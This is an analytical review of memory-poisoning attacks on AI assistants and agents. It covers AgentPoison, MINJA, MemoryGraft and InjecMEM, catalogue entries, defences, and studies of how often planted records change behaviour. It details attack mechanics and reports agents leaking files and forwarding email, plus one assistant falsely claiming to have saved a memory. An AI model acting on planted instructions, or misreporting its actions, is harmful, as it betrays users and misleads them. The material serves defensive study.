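The companies in Microsoft's study wanted customers, but TrapDoor, a campaign that the security firm Socket reported in May 2026, aimed to steal from software developers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it involved more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, on three public libraries from which programmers install code. The earliest activity was on 22 May. The packages were meant to steal wallets, cloud credentials and other secrets from people working on cryptocurrency and AI.

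It is harder to establish whether TrapDoor also planted instructions in the files that coding assistants keep between sessions. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), another AI-generated entry, states that the malware used prompt injection to exploit Claude and Cursor, an AI code editor, and that this enabled the thefts. If so, TrapDoor would resemble a criminal version of MemoryTrap, the Cisco researchers' attack on Claude Code. But the entry's summary doesn't identify any file that held the instructions or any case in which an assistant obeyed them.

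The thefts don't show that an assistant was involved, because several of the packages carried an ordinary script that searched the computer for credentials and tested whether some of them worked. A developer who installed one of these packages might have lost a password to the script alone. To show that an assistant took part, investigators would need a record of a session in which it read the planted instructions and acted on them.

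The technique is plausible. In July 2026, Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* reported that attackers were targeting the configuration files of coding assistants, and described a new class of worm that uses those files to persist and spread through a company's code. If TrapDoor did the same, it would be a stronger example of outsiders trying to control what an assistant does over time than the marketing buttons are. Showing that the attackers succeeded would still require evidence from the assistants.

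### Can agents keep planted facts "for months"?

TechRadar wrote in an August 2026 headline that AI agents can be tricked into remembering fake facts "for months". The article is about a threat model that Forcepoint researcher Syed Hassan Faizan described in a post, *Beyond Prompt Injection*. In Faizan's scenario, hidden text on a web page about travel disruption names a fake travel-support firm as the official provider for emergency bookings, and a company's assistant saves this as a fact. "A month later", the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the firm.

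The month that passes in Faizan's post is part of an invented story. The post comes with a program that simulates the attack without a language model. The program extracts the text of a made-up page, searches it for three patterns that Faizan wrote to match the page's phrases, and saves the matches to a file. When a question contains a word such as "travel", the program inserts the saved text into a ready-made reply. All of this happens in a single run, so the fake fact never has to last from one run to the next. Faizan openly calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

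Forcepoint's marketing page for the same research is less careful. It is headed "Working Exploits, Not Theory" and describes the trigger as delayed, sometimes by weeks. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* says Forcepoint "found" that the fake data surfaces as fact months later. The word "months" probably comes from a line in Faizan's post about what attackers want an agent to believe "weeks or months later". In November, O'Flaherty was still citing Forcepoint's warning as the basis for concern.

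TechRadar also reports that memory poisoning has already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers have demonstrated memory injection against the first three, but those demonstrations didn't last for months either. The headline may well be right, because many memory stores keep a record until someone deletes it. But so far it is a reasonable guess about how long records stay stored, and nobody in this chain of reports observed an agent's behaviour for that long.

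### How security catalogues classify these attacks

Two widely used catalogues now have an entry for memory injection. The American non-profit MITRE maintains one of them, ATLAS, a public list of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its general category, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), covers manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions. One sub-technique covers the current conversation thread and the other covers memory. Microsoft filed the marketing prompts under the memory sub-technique (AML.T0080.000).

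MITRE's *Memory* describes this sub-technique as a way to "persist changes to the LLM to future chat sessions". Taken literally, this is misleading, because the model itself doesn't change. According to the same definition, the memories are stored in a database for each user. The goals mentioned in the general entry are the attacker's, which the attacker furthers by changing how the agent behaves. Neither definition requires the agent to acquire new goals.

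An attack can have a catalogue number without having hurt anyone. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, lists the technique as "Demonstrated", meaning people have shown it in research or controlled environments. The copy dates from April 2026, two months after Microsoft published its study of real attempts.

The other catalogue, OWASP's top ten for AI agents, covers memory injection under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises this entry as planting false knowledge, biasing an agent's logic or triggering risky behaviour "across sessions or agents". The entry is broader than memory injection because it also covers poisoned document collections that an agent searches for information. A separate entry, ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks in which an attacker's input changes what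 the agent is trying to do. The same attack could fit both entries. A memory that makes an assistant favour one brand of boots fits ASI06 whether or not the assistant's goals have changed.

### What would show that behaviour changed

For a marketing link to affect someone, the person has to click it, the assistant has to save the record, and a later session has to retrieve and use it. Different companies can see different parts of this process. Microsoft's security products log the links that arrive in a customer's email and, for customers with Safe Links, who clicked them. Microsoft has published search queries that customers can run on these logs. The queries look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", but also "future" and "cite", so they would also flag a harmless request to cite sources. A correct match shows at most that someone clicked the link, not that the assistant saved the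 record or used it later.

The companies that run the assistants hold the stored memories and are best placed to know which ones the software loads into a session. OpenAI could count the accounts with saved entries that match the known prompts. Microsoft, unusually, runs both the email filter and Copilot, so in principle it could follow a link from the inbox to the memory store, though privacy rules might limit what it can do with customers' data. Its February study doesn't attempt this.

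Users can see some of the evidence themselves. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026) describes a panel in ChatGPT called Memory Sources, which lists the saved memories and past chats behind a personalised answer. The panel is more useful than ChatGPT's memory summary, which OpenAI says may leave out details that the assistant can draw on. If a planted record appears in the panel, the user knows that ChatGPT retrieved it, but not what the answer would have been without it.

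Finding that out takes a comparison. It wouldn't be enough to compare people who clicked a company's button with people who didn't, because the first group was already reading the company's blog and may have talked to the assistant about its products. A better test is to ask the same question many times with the record in place and many times after removing it, keeping everything else the same. The effect of the record is then

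effect = P(recommendation | record present) − P(recommendation | record removed)

Suppose an assistant recommends Northfell boots in 40 out of 100 answers with the planted record and in 35 out of 100 without it. The record's effect is 5 percentage points, even if the panel lists the record every time. Outside researchers could run this test on volunteers' accounts without help from the AI companies. To work out how many people the real links have affected, they would also need the number of accounts that contain such a record, which only the companies can count.

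## How do research attacks plant records in an agent's memory store?

Academic researchers mostly attack agents that they have set up themselves, so they can look inside the memory store, repeat an attack many times and report how often it works, which the demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini rarely did. The attacks differ mainly in how much access the attacker is assumed to have, which ranges from being able to edit the store to only being able to send the agent one message.

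Many of these agents store past tasks and the steps that solved them, rather than notes about a user as a consumer assistant does. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the most similar old ones and places them in the context window as worked examples. The model tends to follow their pattern, which is called in-context learning. This saves an agent from working out again how to search a hospital database, but it also lets an attacker change what the agent does by planting a bad example, without giving it any instructions.

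### AgentPoison and the trigger phrase

In *AgentPoison*, the first well-known attack of this kind, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker can add a few records to the store directly. They argue that this is realistic when an outside company hosts the store, or when the agent draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Planting the records is therefore easy, and the difficulty is getting the agent to retrieve them from among thousands of others.

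The attacker solves this with a trigger, a phrase of a few tokens that appears in the planted records and later in a user's request. A search program chooses the phrase. Let *E*(*q* + *x*) be the embedding of a request *q* with the trigger *x* added. The program computes two averages over many sample requests:

*U*(*x*) = average distance from *E*(*q* + *x*) to the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form

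*C*(*x*) = average distance from *E*(*q* + *x*) to the mean of all the embeddings that contain the trigger

It then searches for the trigger phrase that maximises *U*(*x*) − λ*C*(*x*), where λ weights the second term. A large *U* puts requests containing the trigger in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, and a small *C* packs them closely together. The planted records contain the same phrase, so they fall in that region too and become the nearest matches. The program also requires that the records make the harmful action likely and that the phrase reads fairly naturally. The search needs a copy of the embedding model, although triggers made for one embedding model often worked on others.

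Chen and colleagues tested three agents, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. They planted 20 records among the 23,000 stored experiences of a driving agent, four among the 10,000 Wikipedia passages used by a question-answering agent, and two in the memory of EHRAgent, which writes code to look things up in electronic health records. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests. When they did, they chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The attacker's intended effect occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The agents handled requests without the trigger almost as well as before.

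The abstract's average success rate of over 80% matches the retrieval figure, so it overstates how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. The end-to-end average of 62.6% may also be too high. When EHRAgent ran on Llama 3 with one type of retriever, it retrieved the planted records every time but took the attacker's action in only 21.5% of cases, yet the end-to-end success rate was 65.6%. With no attack, the same agent got only 37.7% of its tasks right. If the end-to-end measure counts ordinary failures, as seems likely from these results, much of that 65.6% would have happened without the attack.

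Chen and colleagues measured wrong answers from the question-answering agent and harmful actions from the other two, such as a sudden stop on the road. In each test, they looked at one response to one request that contained the trigger. Someone has to put the trigger in the request, and an attacker usually can't control what other people type, so a planted record of this kind could stay in the store for years without having any effect.

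### MINJA: planting a record by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access to the memory store nor a trigger. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory store for all its users. The attacker chooses a victim term, such as patient A's identification number, and a target term, such as patient B's. The attacker wants the agent to look up patient B when a doctor asks about patient A, which could lead the doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

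Ideally, the attacker would plant a record that pairs an ordinary question about patient A with reasoning that retrieves patient B's data. But the agent, not the attacker, writes the reasoning, and nothing in an ordinary question about patient A would lead it to look up anyone else. MINJA overcomes this problem in three steps.

The first is to invent a *bridging step*, a short false claim that connects the two patients, such as that the hospital has moved one patient's data into the other's file. The attacker puts this claim at the start of the reasoning in the planted record. An agent that later copies the record will produce the false claim first, and looking up patient B will seem to follow from it. The claim is general enough to fit any question about patient A because the attacker doesn't know what the doctor will ask.

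Next, the attacker has to get the agent to write the bridging step itself. They ask a normal question about patient A and add an *indication prompt*, extra text that leads the agent to the false claim. The agent includes the claim in its reasoning, looks up patient B, and saves the whole exchange as an example of past work.

The question stored in this record still contains the extra text, so it doesn't look much like anything a doctor would type, and a similarity search may miss it. *Progressive shortening* fixes this. The attacker asks again with the last part of the indication prompt removed. The agent retrieves the record it has just saved, copies the reasoning despite the weaker prompt, and saves the result. After four or five rounds of cutting, the extra text is gone. The store now contains a record, written entirely by the agent, that pairs a plain question about patient A with corrupted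 reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested their attack on EHRAgent with two hospital databases, on a shopping agent called RAP in a simulated web shop, and on a question-answering agent they built themselves. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each set-up, the researchers used nine pairs of victim and target terms and mixed the attacker's queries with harmless ones from other users. The agent produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries, which counts as a successful write, and for 76.8% of the later test questions about the victim term. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, one of the hospital databases, to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

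A test counted as a success if the response contained the attacker's reasoning steps. For the question-answering agent, that meant a wrong answer, because the planted rule moved the chosen letter four places along the alphabet. For the shopping agent, the final outcome is less clear, because the 98.9% doesn't measure how many purchases the agent made. *MemAudit* (2026), a study of how to find poisoned records after an attack, used a stricter test, in which the attack succeeded only if the agent completed the purchase of a particular DenTek product for someone shopping for a toothbrush.

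MINJA comes closer than AgentPoison to showing a repeated pattern, because the agent made the same substitution across up to 30 different questions. But the agent had acquired a narrow rule about one patient or product. All of the questions mentioned the victim term, and performance on other questions mostly held steady, falling by less than two percentage points on the shopping and hospital tasks and by ten on the general questions.

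### MemoryGraft and false success stories

An attacker could also teach an agent bad working habits. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted records of supposedly successful tasks that used unsafe shortcuts. In one record, the agent skips the check on a data file and marks it as passed. In others, it sends private data to an outside server. Tags describe each method as validated and safe. Srivastava and He expected the agent to imitate these examples when it met a similar task, a tendency they call the semantic imitation heuristic. The attack needs no trigger, and the later request can be innocent.

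The attack targets DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but contains a block of code. The agent reads the document and runs the code, which builds a memory store of 110 records, ten of them poisoned, and saves it where the agent will find it in later sessions.

Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary data-analysis requests. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. This is partly because the agent combines a keyword search with a similarity search, so a record has to do well in only one of them. The researchers also wrote the poisoned records and the test requests by hand, and both cover many of the same tasks, such as checking file formats and removing personal data. Different requests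 might have given a lower figure.

The MemoryGraft experiment goes only as far as retrieval. The abstract describes "persistent behavioral drift across sessions", but the results don't include how often the agent skipped a check or uploaded a file. Studies of the other attacks report a measured outcome, whether a wrong answer, a tool call or a pattern of conduct, and MemoryGraft doesn't. Srivastava and He acknowledge part of this in their limitations and call for measures of how severe the behaviour is and how stable it is over time.

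The attack also assumes more access than it first appears to. The attacker's code writes the entire store, including the 100 harmless records around the poisoned ones, so the agent never decides whether the shortcuts are worth remembering. MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code, also depended on running the attacker's code.

In October 2026, a separate study, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), tested the imitation claim. Han had one agent ask another to install a tool that would secretly read a file and send back its contents. The receiving agents were Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before the request arrived, Han gave them a memory of an earlier task of the same type. The remembered task had succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with 80 runs per condition.

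| Memory before the request | Agent went along with it | File contents leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 81.2% | 67.5% |
| One failure | 6.2% | 0% |
| A success, then a failure | 41.2% | 17.5% |
| A failure, then a success | 43.8% | 26.2% |

Without such a memory, the agents went along with the request in 40.0% of runs, meaning that they did not refuse outright, even if something else stopped them later. This is firmer evidence about behaviour than MemoryGraft's retrieval counts because the outcome is installing and using a tool.

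The failure condition is the most informative because a record of a failed attempt is just as relevant to the request as a record of a successful one, yet it had the opposite effect. The agents were responding to how the earlier task turned out, as Srivastava and He supposed. Conflicting memories mostly cancelled out, except when OpenClaw had only a weak warning about where the message came from. It then complied in 80% and 90% of runs with conflicting memories, compared with 55% with none. Adding good examples to a poisoned store may therefore not be a reliable fix, though each percentage comes from only 20 runs.

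Han's test also differs from MemoryGraft in that the harmful request came from an attacker during the test, and the memory made the agent more or less willing to accept it. In MemoryGraft the request is harmless, so the danger has to come from the memory alone. An agent that agrees to a bad request because a similar one went well won't necessarily bring an unsafe shortcut into a harmless task. Han notes that in an earlier experiment the agents refused every time when a label marked the success memory as untrusted, so the effect seems to depend on the agent treating the record as its own experience.

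### InjecMEM: one message

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, tried to plant a working record with a single message. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and a fixed reply that the agent should give whenever someone asks about it. The attacker sends the message, the agent answers, and the software logs the exchange as it would any other.

The message has two parts. The first is an *anchor*, a long passage that covers the topic broadly. For health, it names common symptoms, illnesses and treatments. The anchor also prompts the memory system to file the exchange under the right keyword. A question about back pain and one about fever share few words, but both overlap with the anchor. The second part is a *command*, a short string of tokens that makes the model produce the chosen reply.

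A computer search finds the command by trying out replacement tokens and keeping the ones that make the reply more likely. Memory makes this harder than in an ordinary chat, because the attacker can't know what other records will surround the command or where in the prompt it will appear. Tian and colleagues therefore built many mock prompts and inserted the command at different depths. For a candidate command *c* and a chosen reply *y*, the search minimises

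*L*(*c*) = average of −log P(*y* | mock prompt with *c* inserted)

over all the prompts and positions. To calculate this, the attacker needs a copy of the model that the agent runs on. The memory system can remain a black box.

The main test used MemoryOS, an open-source system that groups past conversations by topic, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The store contained conversations on 19 subjects before the attack, and more were added afterwards. The agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of questions on the topic and gave the attacker's reply in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On another system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The attacker's reply was a fixed piece of harmless text in place of a proper answer, and Tian and colleagues didn't test tool calls.

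The 46.5% average hides a decline. The agent retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35.4% across the first 50. The later conversations the researchers added were about other subjects, but the test questions were on the topic, so each one gave the record more competition. If the model kept obeying the command as often as before, the overall success rate across 50 questions would be about 27%.

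A plain-language instruction placed behind the same anchor never produced the attacker's reply. This is surprising because Rehberger's maintenance notice controlled ChatGPT with one ordinary sentence, but the settings were very different. ChatGPT received its saved memories in the system prompt. In this test, a much smaller model had to find the planted text in the middle of a long prompt full of other conversations.

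The optimised command is also fragile. A command made for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, although joining three commands, each made for a different model, worked on all three models. The command also has to reach the later session word for word. MemoryOS keeps the original text of conversations, but a memory manager that extracts facts, like Mem0's, would probably discard or rewrite a string of odd tokens. Tian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

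### Small stores and shared memory

The main objection to the early results is that the planted records competed with so few other records. Chen and colleagues found that almost every attack they tried for comparison did well against the four stored experiences EHRAgent normally starts with, so they added 700 more to make the test harder. Dong and colleagues later tested MINJA on the same agent with the original four, and their other two agents started with none.

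Dong and colleagues tested how MINJA's success rate changes as harmless queries build up. On MIMIC-III, it fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless queries to 31.1% with 100. On the other hospital database it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping task it hardly changed. They suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar from one patient to the next, so harmless records crowd out the planted ones.

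In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the patient-swapping attack on a health-records agent with 50 versions of the indication prompt and found a much steeper fall in success. With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records already in the store, success fell to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

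Six records weakened the attack more than 100 queries had in the earlier study, probably because two of the six were genuine questions about the victim, with correct answers. In Dong and colleagues' tests, none of the harmless queries mentioned the victim. A real patient with a history would usually have genuine records in the store, and a search for that patient should find these first.

The attack recovered when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three, with success rising to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.3% on Llama. But by then the store was supposed to contain only six legitimate records and four planted ones, so a search for ten would have returned all of them, and GPT-4o-mini still followed the planted records less than half the time.

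Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. They may well be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. It used one pair of patients and one test question, and seems to have tested a weaker form of MINJA. The sample prompts they print still mention the swap after shortening, whereas the full attack keeps shortening the prompt until only a plain question remains. They attribute the poor retrieval partly to the second patient's number in the planted queries, which complete shortening would have removed. Their agent also compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, which penalises leftover text heavily.

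Later studies found a similar but smaller effect. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a malicious agent that plants records in a team's shared memory. When the team's software selected which past work to reuse, it retrieved poisoned records in 51.3–58.3% of cases, down from 86.6–100%. The attack was also less persuasive on questions that the other agents could work out themselves. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of several memory systems, likewise found that poisoning was weaker but still effective in stores with a history of harmless conversations, so tests on empty stores overstate the danger.

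The other part of the objection is that MINJA works only if one person's records can turn up in another person's session. Dong and colleagues say shared stores are common and cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as an example. That setting allows OpenAI to train models on a user's conversations, which is different from showing one user's memories to another. They also suggest that an attacker could get around separate stores by hijacking an account, but an attacker who can do that would have little need for MINJA.

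Shared memory stores make more sense inside an organisation. A hospital might reasonably want its agent to learn from every doctor's questions, and Sunil and colleagues assume this setup. MINJA's results are therefore most relevant to workplace agents with many users. To plant a record in a personal assistant's memory, an outsider would still have to use a hostile document or web page.

### Filtering out planted records

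Screening records before the agent saves them has proved hard to calibrate as a defence. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries. A prompt written for the patient swap caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught more kinds of attack but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital queries. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate record a trust score. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 records with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned.

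Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, check records when the agent retrieves them instead. Their defence measures a language model's internal activity when it receives the user's original request and again after it reads a retrieved record. A small classifier then estimates whether the record is drawing the agent away from that request, having been trained on examples of records that do and don't do this. If so, the software discards the record. For closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't see, the defence measures a small open model's activity.

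Across four models, MIND cut AgentPoison's retrieval success from 46.7% to 19.6%. It cut MINJA's injection rate from 49.7% to 4.3%, even though Liu and colleagues had trained the classifier only on AgentPoison. End-to-end success rates fell by less. Averaged over the four models, MINJA's fell from about 31% to 20% and AgentPoison's from about 56% to 31%, but a simple filter that removes unusually worded records did almost as well against AgentPoison.

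In the same study's undefended runs, MINJA's injection rate was 91.8% on DeepSeek-V4 and 3.1% on Qwen3-8B. The stronger model was much easier to poison, perhaps because MINJA needs an agent that can follow the attacker's reasoning and reproduce it. If so, better models alone won't solve the problem.

Attackers have also begun to design attacks to evade filters. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents EvoBreak, an attack in which each stored experience is harmless on its own but the combination is harmful. This would be hard for MIND to detect, because it checks retrieved records one at a time.

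## How often does a planted memory change what an assistant later does?

It depends mostly on what the user asks for next. In the most detailed measurements so far, published in May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues found that assistants often acted on a planted record when the request was related to it, and seldom when it wasn't. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models with open weights, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

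### How the test works

For the write stage, the researchers paired 700 documents with goals, where a goal is what the attacker wants the assistant to remember. The documents included court rulings, emails, computer code and Wikipedia pages. Five hundred of the goals concerned conversational behaviour, such as a preference for a brand, a political belief or a false debt. The other 200 concerned actions by an agent, such as sending backups to an outside server. In each test, the user asked an ordinary question about the document. An AI judge then decided whether anything the assistant saved meant the same as the goal.

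The attack needed one wording that would work with any document and any goal. To find it, one language model proposed wordings, which were tested on a small stand-in model, and another analysed the failures and suggested changes. This cycle was repeated many times. The phrasing of the request mattered much more than its formatting. In a side test on GPT-5.4, direct requests to save the information worked 97.5% of the time, while indirect hints worked only 8.3% of the time.

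To test the retrieval and use stages, the researchers took 400 goals, 200 of each type, and placed each one among harmless memories in a memory store. They then started a new session without the harmful document. Half the requests were goal-adjacent and half were goal-distant. The behaviour sessions were conversations of three to six turns, and the agent sessions were tasks in a simulated OpenClaw workspace.

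The researchers created these records by asking each model outright to save the goals, not through successful attacks. They did this to get natural phrasing, and when a model refused, they used another model's version. Sonnet agreed to save only 56.5% of the agent goals even when the request came from the user. Some of its later results therefore show how it handles memories it would not have written.

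A second AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 4 for signs that the assistant had used the record. Any score above 1 counted as use, even for a single mild hint. The judge's scores matched those of human raters fairly well (weighted kappa 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For agents, attempted actions counted as well as completed ones. The researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and found two mistakes. "Use" therefore covers anything from one unprompted mention of a brand to a leaked file, but most cases were not marginal. GPT-5.4, for example, showed some influence in 42 of 200 conversations and strong influence in 32 of those.

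### Getting the record written

With a memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved the planted record for 99.8% of behaviour goals and 91.5% of agent goals, compared with 64.2% and 6.5% for Sonnet. When Sonnet saved nothing in the agent tests, it explicitly refused in 61% of cases, sometimes warning the user about the hidden instruction. When the two GPT models saved nothing, they almost always answered the question without mentioning the instruction.

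Much of this gap came from the software around the models. The researchers had imitated each company's product, partly from leaked system prompts, and they also swapped the set-ups. GPT-5.5 saved the record in 97% of cases in its own set-up, but in only 3% in Claude's. Sonnet's rate rose from 36% in its own set-up to 77% in GPT's. The GPT set-up presents a document as unlabelled plain text, while Claude's puts tags around it and includes a warning that stored memories may be malicious. Because the swap changed everything at once, it can't show which difference mattered. Sonnet was still more resistant than the other two models in the GPT set-up, where it saved 56% of agent goals, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini.

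A separate memory manager usually lowered the write rate, to between 5.5% and 86.4% depending on the model and type of goal. In this test, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the attack could work only if the assistant repeated the false claim. Across all six assistants, the write rate was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

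The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of four real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted record in 24 of the 25, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it had saved a memory when none was visible in the account. The researchers used only attacks that had already worked on the same model in their own tests, so these figures don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on the public. For Claude, this selection excluded nearly all the agent goals. The high scores do show that the imitation set-ups were similar enough to the real products for successful attacks to work on the real products too. The website tests covered only the write stage, so they don't show what the assistants later did with the records.

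### Related and unrelated requests

The table gives, as percentages, write rates with a memory tool and rates of use when the record was in the model's context. "Related" means goal-adjacent and "unrelated" means goal-distant.

| Model | Behaviour: written | Used, related | Used, unrelated | Agent: written | Used, related | Used, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 42 | 0 | 97.0 | 83 | 14 |
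| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 54 | 0 | 91.5 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 69 | 2 | 6.5 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 83 | 5 | 67.0 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78 | 5 | 81.0 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 85 | 6 | 88.5 | 80 | 11 |

For related requests, the assistants used the record in 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of agent tasks. For unrelated requests, they used it in 0–6% of conversations and 6–17% of agent tasks. Across both kinds of request, agents used the record in 33–53% of tasks. The paper's abstract highlights the 60–89% figure without specifying that it covers only related requests, and its introduction mistakenly calls it a retrieval rate.

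The planted record was in the model's context even when requests were unrelated to it, so a failure to retrieve it doesn't explain the low figures for those requests. According to the appendices, the researchers measured use with every memory loaded, in the system prompt for conversations and in the memory file that OpenClaw loads for agent tasks. The sample sizes confirm this, because each figure for unrelated requests rests on 100 sessions, whereas the memory-selecting model that the researchers tested separately would have retrieved the record in only 3 to 18 of them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each had 100 unrelated conversations with a planted record in context and never used it.

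Pulipaka and colleagues explain the contrast by what they call contextual assimilation. An assistant with a memory is supposed to take account of a user's circumstances, so a planted record is more likely to influence it when the record looks like relevant background. For instance, the assistant treated a false medical condition as a constraint on its advice. It can ignore a record on another subject, as it would a true but irrelevant memory.

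Agents used the planted record in unrelated tasks more often than chat assistants did, probably because many of the agents' tasks were still fairly close to the record's subject. The researchers created the unrelated tasks by shuffling tasks between workspaces. Many of the agent records were worded as rules for any finished report or any software build, and a shuffled task could easily involve finishing a report. A separate test of similarity search supports this explanation. The search picked five memories from a store of 40 to 60, and the planted record was among them 98–99% of the time for unrelated agent tasks, compared with 3–6% for unrelated conversations.

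The study tested each record with one request in one session, so the 13% for GPT-5.5's unrelated agent tasks could mean that every record has about a one-in-eight chance of affecting any given task, or that 13 of the 100 records affect almost every task and the rest affect none. In the second case, a few users would have a problem every day. A single later session also can't show whether the effect fades, which is why *MemoryDojo* follows planted records over a series of sessions.

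The study also lacks a comparison with a clean memory store. One of its planted memories was that the user would choose a KitchenAid mixer over any other brand, but an assistant might recommend KitchenAid to someone asking about mixers anyway. Some of the apparent use of planted memories in related conversations may therefore be coincidence. This is much less of a concern for agent actions, since an agent is unlikely to upload files to an attacker's made-up address by chance.

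### The whole chain

An appendix follows the same records from write to use for five of the models, leaving out DeepSeek. Take GPT-5.5 with 100 agent goals and later requests related to them. The attack wrote 79 records, the memory-selecting model retrieved 78 of those, and the agent used 65. The overall success rate was

79/100 × 78/79 × 65/78 = 65%

With 100 other goals and unrelated requests, the attack wrote 85 records. The selecting model retrieved only 17 of them, and the agent used two, for an overall rate of 2%. If the software had loaded every memory, the overall rates would have been 62% for related requests and 11% for unrelated ones. Selecting memories by relevance hardly reduced the risk for related requests, but it removed most of the remaining risk for unrelated ones.

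Half of the requests in the study were related to the record by design, and a real user's mix will be different. If *r* is the share of requests that are related, and *a* and *d* are the success rates for related and unrelated requests, the average is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*d*

Suppose 5% of a user's tasks are related to the record. With every memory loaded, GPT-5.5's average rate would be 0.05 × 62% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 14%, and more than three-quarters of that would come from unrelated tasks. With relevance selection, the average would be about 5%. For an agent that performs many tasks, a low rate on unrelated requests can therefore matter more than a high rate on related ones.

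The models also compare differently when later use is counted as well as saving. On related behaviour goals, GPT-5.4 saved 94 of 100 records and used 41, while Sonnet saved only 72 but used 52, a larger share of what it saved. On related agent goals, Sonnet stopped nearly all the attacks at the write stage, saving only three records, though it used all three.

### Results from other studies

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, also found a lack of connection between how often a model saved planted content and how often it later acted on it. They tested both steps on five models, using agents for shopping, travel and finance. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the planted content but acted on all the saved content that reached a later context. Llama 3.1 8B saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6%. The overall success rate across all models and settings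 was 41.9%.

That average covers large differences between types of content. False facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to redirect the agent's actions 35.5%, and false preferences only 6.8%. The low figure for preferences seems at odds with the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, in which records promoting a brand were among the most heavily used. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge counted one mild hint as use, whereas Xie and colleagues checked for a specific output or tool call. If an assistant mentioned the attacker's brand and then chose another, the attack might count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

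*ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, most directly challenges the low figures for unrelated requests. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in six of its eight settings the agent saved the planted content every time. One attack, which secretly copied the user's outgoing email to an outsider, succeeded in 80% of trials when the user started the later task and 60% when the task ran on a schedule. Another, which duplicated chat messages, succeeded in 87% and 100% of trials in the same two conditions. The study describes the later tasks as unrelated to the session in which the attack took place. Each setting had only 15 trials, but the rates are far above Sonnet's 6% on unrelated agent tasks.

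The two results are probably compatible, because the studies use "unrelated" differently. A rule about copying email applies to every email the agent sends, whatever its subject. A request can therefore be goal-adjacent, meaning that it meets the rule's condition, even if it has nothing to do with the web page that planted the rule. The maintenance notice that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT is the extreme case, since anything the user asked met its condition. An attacker who wants a wide effect can therefore pick a common condition. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) takes this approach with an attack called GhostWriter, whose records have no effect until a request closely resembles a targeted one, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting.

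An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's work. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would do its job normally while following a planted rule. In one example, an imported note leads the agent to remember the wrong company as the recipient of expense payments. Someone later deletes the note, and the user asks for a routine expense summary. The agent produces a complete summary that names the wrong company.

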